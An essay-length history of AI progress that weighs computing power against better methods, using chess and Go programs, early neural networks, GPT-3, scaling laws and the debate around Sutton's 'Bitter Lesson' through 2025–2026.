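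Neil Thompson and his colleagues calculated that computing power explained 88 percent of the variation in the programs' strength, leaving 12 percent for everything else, including better programming. But programming also improved over those sixty years, and the 88 percent includes the effect of any improvements that coincided with faster computers. We therefore can't tell from this figure how strong the programs would have become if only the computers had changed.

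### Why chess rewards speed

A chess program can list every legal move, and no other move is possible. It can also simulate the game perfectly with very little computation, since making a move changes only a few numbers in memory. Even after 13 plies, the simulated position is exactly the one those moves would produce. If a robot's predictions about a kitchen were right 95 percent of the time at each step, it would get all 13 steps right only about half the time, and searching faster would not help.

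A chess program can also usefully score an unfinished game. Counting pieces is crude, but the side with an extra rook usually wins, and a deep search corrects many errors. Programs have no comparable way to score a half-written letter or a half-finished conversation.

Because each game has a clear result, programmers can tell whether a change was an improvement by playing enough games with and without it. A program can also use the results to adjust itself. Samuel's checkers program, running on a computer with 10 kilobytes of memory, changed the weights in its scoring after wins and losses until it could beat Samuel, who was a mediocre player.

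Few of the everyday problems Minsky wrote about have all these properties. A reader can therefore accept all the results of the chess experiments and still doubt that faster computers would help with common sense.

### McCarthy's fruit flies and Moravec's supercomputers

The Russian researcher Alexander Kronrod called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists use to study inheritance. McCarthy liked the comparison but thought AI researchers had made poor use of chess. He wrote that it was as if geneticists after 1910 had organised fruit-fly races and concentrated on breeding winners. He predicted that once people better understood the mechanisms that heavy computation was replacing, they could build human-level chess programs that did far less computation.

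One such mechanism he had in mind was dividing a position into parts, analysing each part separately and then considering how the parts affect one another. People do this, whereas chess programs treated the position as a whole. Koller and Biermann also felt there must be a more efficient way to play, but admitted they had no idea what it was.

The history of the 1970s counts somewhat against McCarthy. Programmers tried to make chess programs more like people, but those programs lost to ones that searched everything. McCarthy could fairly answer that the programmers had imitated people badly because they didn't understand how people choose which lines to follow. That lack of understanding also explains why researchers kept buying faster machines, since they knew how to use more speed but not how to find the missing mechanism.

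Moravec saw chess as the one field that had received enough computing power. His chart *AI's Sudden Boil* shows AI programs running at about 1 MIPS for three decades, with chess as the major visible exception. Because the game was prestigious, computer companies offered their most powerful machines and researchers built special hardware. Moravec told Hanson that the companies' supercomputers were often just being tested before delivery to nuclear weapons laboratories.

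*Agony to ecstasy* (Moravec, 1998) traces the rise in chess programs' ratings from about 800 in 1956 to more than 2,700 in 1997. Moravec credited a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, careful adjustment of the scoring, and "especially" a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could explore. With ideal pruning, ten million times the speed adds about nine plies. At the 217 points per ply that Condon and Thompson measured, nine plies are worth about 1,950 points, close to the rise of about 1,900 in Moravec's figures. Part of this agreement must be luck, because the earliest programs did not prune ideally and the value of a ply shrinks at greater depths.

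Chess got fast computers when other fields did not, but it also differed from them in having exact rules, a perfect simulator and a usable score. Its success therefore doesn't show what supercomputers would have done for, say, language.

Most of Deep Blue's speed was also usable only for chess. Moravec rated it at 3 million MIPS for chess but only about 1,000 MIPS as a general-purpose computer, no more than a good PC of 2003. IBM's engineers could put so much speed into 480 chess chips because they knew exactly which operations a chess program repeats. Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who joined the 1998 discussion of Moravec's paper, suggested using reprogrammable chips to get the same speed for other tasks. He guessed that $6,000 worth of them would match Deep Blue. If so, he wrote, the hardware for human-level AI already existed and the rest was "'merely' a small matter of programming".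 But people did not know what to program into the chips to produce general AI.

### Hanson's selection argument

Chess was also one of the fields Hanson had in mind when he objected that many AI researchers avoided problems limited by computing power and chose ones limited by knowledge. If those researchers had classified the fields correctly, people could learn little about common sense from the progress of chess programs.

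Moravec replied that the researchers had sorted them wrongly, because unconscious thought required trillions of operations per second "as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". Hanson noticed that the point about knowledge partly conceded the other side's case, and asked whether Moravec granted that faster hardware might not speed up acquiring that knowledge.

Moravec answered indirectly, saying that bigger AI systems would require much more attention to detail, experimentation and data gathering than anyone had yet managed. He expected a commercial robot industry to pay for this work. In effect, he conceded that a lack of knowledge was part of the problem at the time, but predicted that machines and companies would collect that knowledge later.

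Neither man could settle the matter with examples that everyone already considered limited by computing power. They needed a field where experts blamed a missing mechanism and where someone later tried large amounts of computing, and Go became that field.

### Why search failed at Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory. After one move by each side there are about 130,000 possible positions, compared with 400 in chess. If a typical position offers 250 moves, searching eight plies with ideal pruning takes about 2,600 times as many positions as in chess, and a computer a thousand times faster can search only 2.5 plies deeper.

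Go was difficult for programs because it has many possible moves and because its positions are hard to judge. All stones are alike, so counting them is a poor guide to who is winning, and a group that looks safe may turn out to be dead many moves later. Programmers had no quickly computed score comparable to counting pieces in chess, and searching deeper helps little if the program cannot judge the positions at the end of the search.

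McCarthy thought Go showed that programs lacked the mechanism people use to divide a position into parts. Dividing the position could greatly reduce the search. Suppose the board has ten separate fights, each with ten sensible moves. A program that treats them together has 100 moves to consider at each ply and reaches 100 million positions after four plies. If it could analyse each fight separately, it would reach only 10,000 positions per fight, or 100,000 in total. But it would then have to work out how the fights affect one another, which nobody knew how to program. McCarthy called the state of Go programs a "scandalous weakness" and expected AI research to overcome it sooner or later.

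Brooks predicted in 2001 that even computers with the processing power of the human brain would not play a good game of Go "using brute-force search alone". Moravec's figures support him. A computer running at 100 million MIPS and using 16,000 instructions per position, as for chess, would examine about a trillion Go positions in three minutes. With ideal pruning, it would search only about ten plies ahead in a game that commonly lasts more than 200 moves. The astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* in 1997 that it might take a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go.

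### How programs learned to play Go

Go programs improved greatly in 2006, when programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search, a way to judge a position without a formula for scoring it. The program plays the game to the end many times, choosing moves partly at random, and counts how often each side wins. It plays more trial games with moves that have done well so far, but occasionally tests neglected ones, so it searches the promising lines most deeply. Soon a program reached the level of an advanced amateur on a small 9-by-9 board.

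The new idea was to replace judgement with thousands of trial games. This requires only the rules and the final result, both of which Go provides exactly. Running the old programs on a faster computer would not have produced the idea, but it was a way to use computing power. The more games the computer can play in the time available, the better its estimates.

AlphaGo, from the AI company DeepMind, added neural networks to Monte Carlo tree search. One network, trained at first on games between people, identified moves worth considering. Another estimated who was winning. The networks addressed both problems that had made full-width search fail, and the tree search combined their outputs. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in 2016.

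In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Brundage (2016) tried to separate how much the new methods and the hardware each contributed. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, far more than any earlier Go program. DeepMind also tested smaller versions. With 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than the best earlier programs, one of which used nearly as many ordinary processors and no graphics processors. AlphaGo's rating rose from about 2,200 for the smallest version to well over 3,000 for the largest, roughly from amateur to professional strength.

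Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was probably better than earlier programs on equal hardware, but by much less than the headlines implied. He thought the same methods would probably not have produced a superhuman player ten or twenty years earlier. Neil Thompson and colleagues estimated that AlphaGo used roughly 7,500 times as much computing power against Lee Sedol as Deep Blue had used against Kasparov.

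Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest earlier Go programs, expected computers to need another decade to beat a top professional. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in computer Go ratings and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was one year too early. Coulom knew better than almost anyone what his program lacked, but Yamashita's forecast was more accurate. This is only one case, and the trend reflected new methods as well as faster machines.

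DeepMind's next programs, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, learned without any human games. Jones (2021) explains the method in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. A network that starts with random settings suggests moves, a tree search looks ahead to improve on them, and the program plays against itself with the improved moves. Training then adjusts the network to suggest the moves the search favored and to predict who won. The search now starts from better suggestions and finds still better moves, and the cycle repeats. AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating of 5,135, compared with about 3,800 for the best human player.

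Jones applied the AlphaZero method to Hex, a simpler board game, and trained about 200 networks on boards of different sizes. Each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points until the program approached perfect play. Strength rose smoothly, though Jones had wondered whether it would jump at some point, which might have meant that a network had discovered a key insight. Ten times as much training also let a program play equally well with about a fifteenth of the computation during the game. Training can therefore replace much of the computation that Deep Blue had to do at every move.

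People still had to decide how to use the computation. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) studied two board games other than Go and chess. They suggested that the networks in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero may have been up to a hundred times too small for the amount of training they received. If the results carry over to Go and chess, which Neumann and Gros did not assume, DeepMind could have built stronger programs with the same computation.

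Brooks was right, since none of these programs used brute-force search alone, and McCarthy was right that Go programs lacked an essential mechanism. But DeepMind's engineers did not have to understand how people divide a board into separate fights. They wrote a procedure that used millions of games to learn useful ways to judge positions, which required a great deal of computing power.

### A modern chess program on a 1994 PC

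One can also test the argument in the other direction, by running a new program on an old computer. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, did this for Stockfish 8, a strong traditional chess program that uses alpha-beta search and human-written scoring rules. He limited the number of positions it could examine and had it play 10,000 matches against slower versions of itself and older programs. He then used old speed tests to work out which computers could have examined that many positions.

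Stockfish needed only 68 MIPS to reach Kasparov's rating of 2,850. A 1994 PC with a 486 processor ran at about 70 MIPS, so with a better program, a desktop computer could have matched the world champion three years before Deep Blue did. At 16,000 instructions per position, Stockfish running at 68 MIPS examines about 4,000 positions a second. Deep Blue examined nearly 50,000 times as many.

Hippke puts the advantage of modern programs at a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power, or slightly more than ten years. This is smaller than the gap to Deep Blue because he compares modern programs with the best programs on ordinary computers, which had quite soon become more efficient than Deep Blue. In early 2003, the program Deep Junior drew a six-game match with Kasparov on a computer of perhaps 15,000 MIPS, 1/200 of the speed Moravec attributed to Deep Blue.

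Hippke's experiment overstates the 486's performance because he simulated the slower processors of old machines but not their smaller memories. He estimated that his figures for computing power could be off by 20 percent, and were certainly off by less than half, but an error of that size hardly matters when the effect is a hundredfold. He also found that the advantage of modern programs shrinks on still older machines, because no program can do much with very little computation.

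McCarthy correctly predicted that people would build chess programs that play at the highest human level with far less computation than Deep Blue. But they did so without discovering how people play. Stockfish 8 still searches an enormous number of lines and treats the position as a whole, but it spends much less effort on bad lines than Deep Blue did.

Even his claim about the computers of the 1970s may hold for chess. Between 68 and 100,000 MIPS, Stockfish gained about 170 rating points for each tenfold increase in speed. If the same rate held at lower speeds, it would still be rated about 2,500 at 1 MIPS, far above an ordinary club player. The real rating would be lower, perhaps much lower, given Hippke's findings on very slow machines. With the right program, a computer from 1977 might still have played master-level chess, if the program fitted into its memory.

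It is much less clear that anyone could have found the program in 1977 or 1994. Most improvements to a mature chess program are small. By Heinz's method, it takes about 18,500 games to show that a change is worth 5 Elo points. At the usual three minutes a move, a single PC would need about 14 years to play them. Stockfish's developers use much faster games, but they still use many volunteers' computers to play tens of thousands of games for each change they test. The program that would have made a 1994 PC a match for Kasparov is partly a product of later computing power.

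Neural networks are harder to run on old computers. Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, a program modelled on AlphaZero, needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000 on old processors. Some of its larger networks would not run on old machines. A 1994 PC that could have run a small network could not have trained it in any reasonable time.

Moravec was right that people would master games as their computers got faster, and he said so about chess when many of his colleagues considered speed secondary. But he gave too little credit to better programs. They contributed a factor of 100 to 1,000, equivalent to two or three tenfold increases in speed, compared with the eight that chess programs got from hardware between 1957 and 2019. This large contribution suggests that better programs deserve more credit than the 12 percent left over in the calculation by Neil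 Thompson and his colleagues. New methods mattered even more in Go, where the same calculation attributes only 49 percent of the variation to computing power.

The history of Go also weakens Hanson's argument, though it doesn't refute it. In 2003 experts rightly considered Go knowledge-limited, given the programs of the time. It became compute-limited when programmers found methods that let programs acquire the missing knowledge by playing. So the researchers who avoided compute-limited fields could have judged their own programs correctly and still been wrong about what faster computers would eventually make possible. But Go, like chess, has exact rules, a perfect simulator and a clear winner, so a program can play itself millions of times without any help from the outside world. Nobody can generate experience of ordinary life that way, so success at Go left open whether computers could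 acquire common sense by similar means.

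## Why neural networks improved with scale, and why few expected general AI from them

Around 2003, researchers used neural networks mainly for tasks like reading handwriting or predicting the next word. Programs for these tasks have to learn from examples that people have produced, whereas a Go program can generate its own by playing games against itself. The networks worked better when they were larger and had more examples, which required faster computers, but hardly anyone thought they would lead to general AI.

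### How training works

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the right answer. For each parameter *w*, the computer works out the gradient ∂*L*/∂*w*, which is how fast the loss *L* rises as *w* increases. It then replaces *w* with *w* − *ε* × ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *ε* is a small number that sets the size of the step. If the gradient is 2 and *ε* is 0.001, the computer lowers that parameter by 0.002. It repeats this for every training example, usually going through the full set several times.

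The obvious way to find the gradients is to change each parameter slightly in turn, rerun the network and measure the change in the loss. With 60,000 parameters, this takes 60,000 runs for each example. Back-propagation finds all the gradients in a single pass backwards through the layers from the output, so a training step takes only about three times as much computation as running the network once. Engineers in control theory had described the idea in the early 1960s, but it did not become popular for neural networks until the mid-1980s. This twenty-year delay supports the programming side of the debate, since a faster computer could not have made up for not knowing the method.

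Even with back-propagation, training a neural network takes a lot of computation. The total is the computation per example times the number of examples times the number of passes through them. For the same number of passes, a network ten times as large, trained on ten times as many examples, needs a hundred times as much computation.

### Networks that read digits

Yann LeCun's group at AT&T built some of the best-known networks of the period. LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, described one that read handwritten postal codes. It misread 1 percent of the digits when allowed to reject another 9 percent as unreadable.

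The network was convolutional, which means each unit in its early layers receives only a small patch of the image, and units for different patches share the same connection strengths. The end of a pen stroke looks much the same wherever it appears, so the network has to learn to detect it only once. LeCun and his colleagues thought a network would do well on new images only if its designers built in some of this kind of knowledge about the problem.

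By 1998 the group had faster computers and 60,000 training images. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) compared three generations of the group's networks on 10,000 new digits. LeNet-1, with about 2,600 parameters, misread 1.7 percent of them, LeNet-4, with 17,000, misread 1.1 percent, and LeNet-5, with 60,000, misread 0.95 percent. Adding 540,000 distorted copies of the training images lowered LeNet-5's error rate to 0.8 percent. A commercial system built around LeNet-5 read millions of bank cheques.

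LeNet-5 took two to three days to train on a single 200-megahertz processor. Training it in 1989 would have taken several weeks and required more images than LeCun's group had, so nobody considered building it. LeCun and colleagues attributed the progress of the previous decade to cheap computers with fast arithmetic, large collections of examples, and better learning methods, so both sides of the debate were partly right about their field.

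### A neural language model in 2003

Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003), in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, trained networks to predict the next word of a text. The usual method was to count how often each word followed the two, three or four words before it. These counts provide no information about sequences that have never occurred before, which include most long ones.

Bengio's networks represented each word by a list of 30 to 100 numbers, which training adjusted along with the other parameters. Words that appear in similar places, such as "cat" and "dog", should end up with similar numbers without anyone labelling them as alike. A network trained on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" will then give a fairly high probability to "A dog was running in a room", even if that sentence was not in its training data.

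The largest of these networks used the previous five words and a vocabulary of about 18,000. By the formula in the paper, it had 11.9 million parameters. Bengio and colleagues trained it on 14 million words of Associated Press news, which took three weeks on 40 processors and would have taken more than two years on one. They stopped after five passes through the text, with no sign that more training would make the network worse.

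They measured the results by perplexity. A perplexity of 100 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 100 equally likely words. On the news text, the network combined with a simple counting model reached 109, against 117 for the best counting model alone. On a much smaller collection, with 800,000 training words, the best combination reached 252, against 312.

The network's advantage was therefore much larger on the small collection than on the large one. A reader in 2003 could reasonably have guessed that with more text, counting methods would do as well as the network. Incomplete training of the larger network could also have explained the difference, but this was hard to test because five passes through the text took three weeks.

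### More text for simple methods

Michele Banko and Eric Brill, two researchers at Microsoft, wanted to improve a grammar checker. They first tried giving existing learning methods far more text, rather than designing a new method or refining an old one, and reported the results in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001).

The task was to fill a gap in a sentence by choosing between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than" or "principal" and "principle". Training examples needed no hand labeling, because any well-edited text already contains the right answers. Earlier work on this task had used at most a million words. Banko and Brill collected a billion, from news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature, and tested the programs on a million words from the *Wall Street Journal* that they had kept out of the training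 text.

They compared four learning methods on ten sets of confusable words, including the perceptron, a neural network with a single layer of adjustable connections. The simplest method only recorded which word had appeared most often between the same two neighbours. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in text, and it was still rising at a billion words. Going from a million words to a billion cut the error rate from 3.8 percent to 1.2 percent for "then" and "than", and from 18.2 percent to 9.8 percent for "among" and "between".

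The choice of method mattered less than the amount of text. Banko and Brill noted in a companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, that the worst method with about 20 million words beat the best with one million. The simplest method was among the best with a million words but the worst with a billion, so researchers who spent years comparing methods on small collections may have chosen the wrong ones.

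The companion paper also shows how researchers could have missed this. When Banko and Brill plotted accuracy up to a million words on a linear scale, the curve seemed to level off. But if each tenfold increase in data brings the same gain, going from 900,000 words to a million adds less than a twentieth as much accuracy as going from one million to ten million, so the curve looks flat at the end however much improvement is still to come.

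More text could not fix every error. Banko and Brill examined a sample of the errors that one method still made after a billion words, and judged that 57 percent involved informative words the program had never seen, which more text could fix. In another 42 percent, the nearby words the program used did not contain enough information to decide, so it needed a better way to represent the sentence. McCarthy would have said something similar. One of the methods in the companion study also could not run on more than 100 million words, so extra text was useless without a computer that could process it.

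### Reasons for doubt

Neither result looked like the beginning of general AI. Bengio and his colleagues suggested that better language models would help with speech recognition, translation and finding documents. In his 2001 essay, Brooks wrote that researchers mostly used neural networks as components inside more traditional programs. LeNet-5 was one part of a cheque-reading system and could only classify an image as one of ten digits.

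This was also McCarthy's objection to learning programs in general. A program can learn only the facts and behaviour that its designers have given it a way to represent. LeNet-5 could not learn that a cheque is a promise to pay, however many cheques it read, because it had no way to represent that fact. Bengio's largest network could not use anything more than five words earlier.

Networks with more layers can represent more complicated things, but they were hard to train. At each layer, back-propagation multiplies the gradient by the slope of each unit's response, which for a common type of unit is never more than a quarter. Unless large connection strengths compensate, the gradient shrinks by a factor of at least 65,000 over eight layers, and the first layers hardly learn. Sepp Hochreiter, then a student in Munich, analysed the problem in 1991. LeNet-5 had seven layers and trained well,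 but its designers had restricted its connections and carefully chosen its units and starting values.

Theory also gave people a reason to keep networks small. LeCun and colleagues cited a rule for how much worse a program does on new examples than on those it trained on:

*E*(test) − *E*(train) ≈ *k* × (*h*/*P*)^*α*

Here *E*(test) and *E*(train) are the two error rates, *P* is the number of training examples, *h* measures how complicated a rule the program can learn, *α* is between 0.5 and 1, and *k* is a constant. If *α* is 0.5, a tenfold increase in *h* with the same number of examples makes the gap between the error rates about three times as large. The group's plain networks with hundreds of thousands of parameters did reasonably well after training on only 60,000 images, although the formula would lead one to expect a very large network to memorise its examples and do badly on anything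 else. LeCun and colleagues called this "somewhat of a mystery".

People also doubted that they could get enough examples. Most language tasks needed text that experts had labeled by hand, and the standard collection had stayed at about a million words since 1992. Banko and Brill estimated that checking the part of speech of every word in a billion-word text would take 1.5 million hours and cost $15 million. They tried to avoid this work by having programs label new text. Accuracy at choosing between "then" and "than" rose from 96.2 percent to 97.2 percent with 100 million words of such text, but fell to 95.9 percent with 500 million, because the programs were also learning from their own mistakes.

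Other methods recognized digits as accurately as neural networks. A support vector machine looks for the boundary between two classes that stays as far as possible from the examples on either side. This problem has one best solution, so training does not get stuck on a worse one. Versions with no built-in knowledge of images got 1.1 to 1.4 percent of the digits wrong, and would have done equally well if someone had scrambled the pixels in the same way in every picture. A modified version, which also trained on shifted copies of the images closest to the boundary, matched LeNet-5's error rate of 0.8 percent. It needed roughly 70 times as much computation as LeNet-5 to read a digit, but a researcher who cared about accuracy and clear theory had little reason to prefer a neural network.

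### Five layers instead of three

Brooks gave the number of layers as an example of a wrong parameter that somebody would already have corrected by chance. He allowed that networks might work better with "five layers of artificial neurons, rather than today's standard of three", but he thought theorists would by then have analysed such a success and rapid progress would have followed.

People had found that extra layers helped. In the 1998 comparison, a plain network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) of 300 units misread 4.7 percent of the digits. Widening that layer to 1,000 units more than tripled the parameters but only reduced the error rate to 4.5 percent. Adding a second hidden layer of 100 units to the original network increased the parameters by about an eighth and reduced the error rate to 3.05 percent. This improvement was useful for reading digits, but nobody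 would have considered it a breakthrough in AI.

A larger test required faster hardware. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland trained a plain network with five hidden layers and 12 million parameters on the same digits. They used a graphics processor, a chip designed for computer games that does many simple calculations at once, along with ordinary back-propagation and a steady supply of distorted images. The network got 0.35 percent wrong, less than half LeNet-5's error rate. It had 200 times as many parameters as LeNet-5, which more than made up for its lack of convolution.

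Brooks was right that changing the number of layers would not produce general AI by itself. But researchers could not search for better combinations quickly. A run of LeNet-5 took two to three days, so trying 20 combinations would have taken about seven weeks. The combination that worked also required more layers, far more parameters, far more examples and many times the computing speed, all at the same time. Someone who changed only one of these would have seen a modest gain and stopped.

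### From graphics processors to GPT-3

In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues at the University of Toronto trained deep networks one layer at a time before adjusting the whole network. This revived interest in deep networks, and for a few years the new method seemed necessary. Cireşan's result showed that, with enough computing power, deep networks could be trained without it.

In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a competition to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Their network, later known as AlexNet, had eight layers and 60 million parameters. They used two graphics processors to train it for five to six days on 1.2 million labelled photographs. The right category was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3 percent of the test images, compared with 26.2 percent for the next-best entry. Most computer-vision researchers switched to neural networks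 within a few years.

Convolution and back-propagation were more than twenty years old by then. The labelled photographs came from ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had built by paying thousands of people over the internet. Money and organisation had thus dealt with the shortage of labels. Two newer ideas also helped. AlexNet used units whose slope is 1 whenever they are active, which keeps the gradient from shrinking and made a smaller test network train about six times as fast. The team also switched off random units during training to discourage the network from memorising the training images. These ideas improved the program, but they were small changes to a known design, and the team expected better results just from waiting for faster processors and more images.

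The transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, was a larger change. Earlier language networks either used a fixed number of preceding words, as Bengio's did, or read a text one word at a time and carried everything relevant forward in a summary. A transformer represents each word as a list of numbers and scores how relevant every other word is to it. It converts the scores into proportions, then mixes the other words' numbers in those proportions. A pronoun can thus take information directly from a name hundreds of words earlier. The computer can also process all the words of a training text at once, which is what graphics processors are good at.

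The transformer addresses part of McCarthy's complaint, because it can represent relations between any words in a passage. It was a new idea that computing power alone would not have supplied. It is less clear whether it was the kind of fundamental idea that McCarthy's majority had been waiting for. Its inventors wanted better and faster translation and had no theory of common sense. One of the design's main advantages was making good use of more computing power.

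Language models also avoided the shortage of labels, for the same reason that Banko and Brill's task did. The right answer is the next word in the text, so any text can be used for training.

OpenAI then tested what size alone could do. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2 the year before, and nearly the same design. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the essayist Gwern called that design "magnificently obsolete" and estimated that training had cost about $5 million. He had expected the gains from size to be tapering off by then, but they were not. GPT-3 could also often do a new task, such as unscrambling words, from a few examples and without further training. Nobody had designed it to do this, and GPT-2 mostly could not.

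| Network | Year | Parameters | Training examples | Training computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 1998 | 60,000 | 60,000 images | about 3 × 10¹² FLOP |
| Bengio's largest network | 2003 | 12 million | 14 million words | about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP |
| AlexNet | 2012 | 60 million | 1.2 million images | about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | about 300 billion words and parts of words | about 3 × 10²³ FLOP |

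GPT-3 took roughly 75 million times as much computation as Bengio's largest network. Even if computing power per dollar had doubled every year from 2003 to 2020, it would have grown only about 130,000-fold. The rest of the increase had to come from spending far more money, and OpenAI is unlikely to have spent that much without some reason to expect results.

Researchers still debate why size helps, but Gwern offered one explanation. A network can memorise a few sums, but it cannot store all of the about 8 billion sums of two five-digit numbers. Once the training text contains enough different sums, connections that actually do addition predict the answers better than a long memorised list and take up less of the network. On this account, a small network trained on little text learns shortcuts, while a large one trained on varied text eventually has to learn the rule.

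### Scaling laws

OpenAI had a reason to expect that GPT-3 would work. Earlier in 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, had trained many language models of different sizes and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve:

*L*(*N*) = (*N*c / *N*)^*α*

*L* is the average loss per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. The loss for one token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a perfect prediction has a loss of 0. *N* is the number of parameters, excluding those that only store the vocabulary. *N*c is a constant, about 8.8 × 10¹³, and *α*, about 0.076, sets how quickly the loss falls as the network grows.

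For GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters, *N*c/*N* is about 58,700, and raising this to the power 0.076 gives a loss of 2.30. That corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−2.30), or about 10 percent, for the right token. For 175 billion parameters, the loss is 1.60 and the probability is about 20 percent. So making the network 117 times as large roughly doubles the probability it gives to the right token. The formula assumes more training text than GPT-3 had, so the real gain was somewhat smaller.

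Because the exponent is so small, ten times as many parameters reduce the loss by only 16 percent, and halving it takes about 9,000 times as many. Kaplan and his colleagues found similar curves for the amounts of text and computation. With these curves, companies could estimate how much better the next model would predict text before spending the money on it, which researchers waiting for a new idea had never been able to do.

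The curves did not predict what a model would be able to do. A model with a loss near 1.6 can learn a task from a few examples, while one with a loss of 2.3 mostly cannot, but nothing in the formula implies this difference. The curves also depend on how people train the networks. In 2022 DeepMind found that companies had been building networks too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Its 70-billion-parameter model, trained on more than four times as much text, beat a model four times its size that had taken about as much computation to train.

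### The Bitter Lesson

Rich Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on learning by trial and error, made the most influential case against building human knowledge into programs. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he reviewed seventy years of AI and concluded that general methods that take advantage of computation had proved the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin".

He explained that researchers kept getting this wrong because the available computing power hardly changes during a single project, so the quickest way to improve a program is to add what people know about the problem. This works at first and is satisfying, but it makes programs more complicated and harder to scale up. When computers are much faster a few years later, someone with a simpler program that uses the extra speed overtakes everyone else.

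Besides chess and Go, he cited a speech recognition competition sponsored in the 1970s by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others won with statistical methods that did far more computation. In vision, researchers had written programs that looked for edges or cylinders, which were later replaced by neural networks that learned what to look for.

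Sutton thought search and learning were the two kinds of method that could use unlimited computation. He advised researchers to stop looking for simple ways to describe space, objects or other minds, because the world is endlessly complicated. He thought they should build in only the methods that can discover such things.

Sutton's view is nearly the opposite of McCarthy's. McCarthy took heavy computation as a sign that the designers didn't understand the task. Sutton could agree but answer that they don't need to, because a learning program can find what they don't understand. Cyc, AlexNet and GPT-3 all fit Sutton's account. But search and learning methods are programs too, and people had to invent back-propagation and the transformer. Sutton's argument is strong against the claim that people must first work out how thinking works or write down what everyone knows, but much weaker against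 the claim that progress depended on ideas, since he wanted researchers to look for better ways of learning.

### Replies from Brooks and Nielsen

Six days later, Brooks (2019) replied in *A Better Lesson* that the human work had only moved elsewhere. Convolutional networks were among the most celebrated successes of learning, but people had designed them to recognise an object anywhere in an image. Without that feature, he thought, training would take many orders of magnitude more computation. People also chose each network's design and put their knowledge into the labels of huge training sets. He called leaving out this work "sleight of hand".

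The digit networks partly support Brooks. Convolution allowed LeNet-5 to use only 60,000 parameters, while Cireşan's network, which lacked it, needed 12 million. But Cireşan's network was also more accurate, so convolution saved computation but was not essential. Brooks could answer that Cireşan's team had put their knowledge into the distorted images, because people decided which distortions leave a 7 looking like a 7.

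Brooks also objected that a person may need only a handful of examples where a network needs millions or billions. To show what networks lacked, he described one that mistook a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it for a speed-limit sign. People don't make that mistake because they know stop signs are red. A year later GPT-3 could pick up some new tasks from a handful of examples, but only after training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

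His practical objections were that training already cost more than universities could afford, that Moore's law was slowing, and that a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts while a brain uses 20. He was right about universities, but companies paid for much larger models and bought more processors when single processors stopped improving as quickly.

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who has written about neural networks, questioned Sutton's history of chess, crediting Deep Blue's success to both search and expert knowledge. Deep Blue searched on an enormous scale, but it also scored positions with about 8,000 features, many of which came from expert analysis of games that its predecessors had lost. One feature, which mattered in the second game against Kasparov in 1997, treated a rook as only half blocked by the pawn in front of it if that pawn might soon capture another pawn.

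AlphaZero later learned chess without any such features, which fits Sutton's view. But Nielsen guessed that AlphaZero's method, run on 1997 computers, would have lost badly to Deep Blue. He also pointed out that when Sutton said which methods win "ultimately", that could mean in five years or a hundred. If Sutton's method needs a computer that won't exist for another twenty years, a researcher today may do better to build in some knowledge.

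Nielsen also thought Sutton had chosen examples that suited him. For factoring large numbers into primes, better mathematics had contributed far more than faster computers. In some areas of physics, networks fail almost completely unless people build in the symmetries of the problem. And nobody used neural networks to make operating systems or pocket calculators, which Nielsen thought was decades off if it ever happened. By 2026 a network could rewrite Bun, replacing much of the programmers' work, but it produced an ordinary program of the kind programmers write.

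### Scale and new ideas in 2025 and 2026

In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) accepted that Sutton's lesson had repeatedly proved right, but asked which problems were enough like search and learning for it to apply. By then, some of the people most closely associated with scale had doubts about language models.

Sutton was one of them. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models imitate what people write and do not learn from the consequences of their own actions. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake these models. This was consistent with his essay, which asked for programs that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", because a model trained on human text contains a great deal of what people have discovered.

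Sutskever, who had worked on AlexNet and then co-founded OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that AI had been in an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025 and was returning to an age of research, this time with big computers. He thought making models a hundred times larger would improve but not transform them, because they still generalised much worse than people. LeCun, who was leaving Meta to start his own company, also doubted that predicting text would lead to human-level AI. He wanted networks that learn how the physical world behaves.

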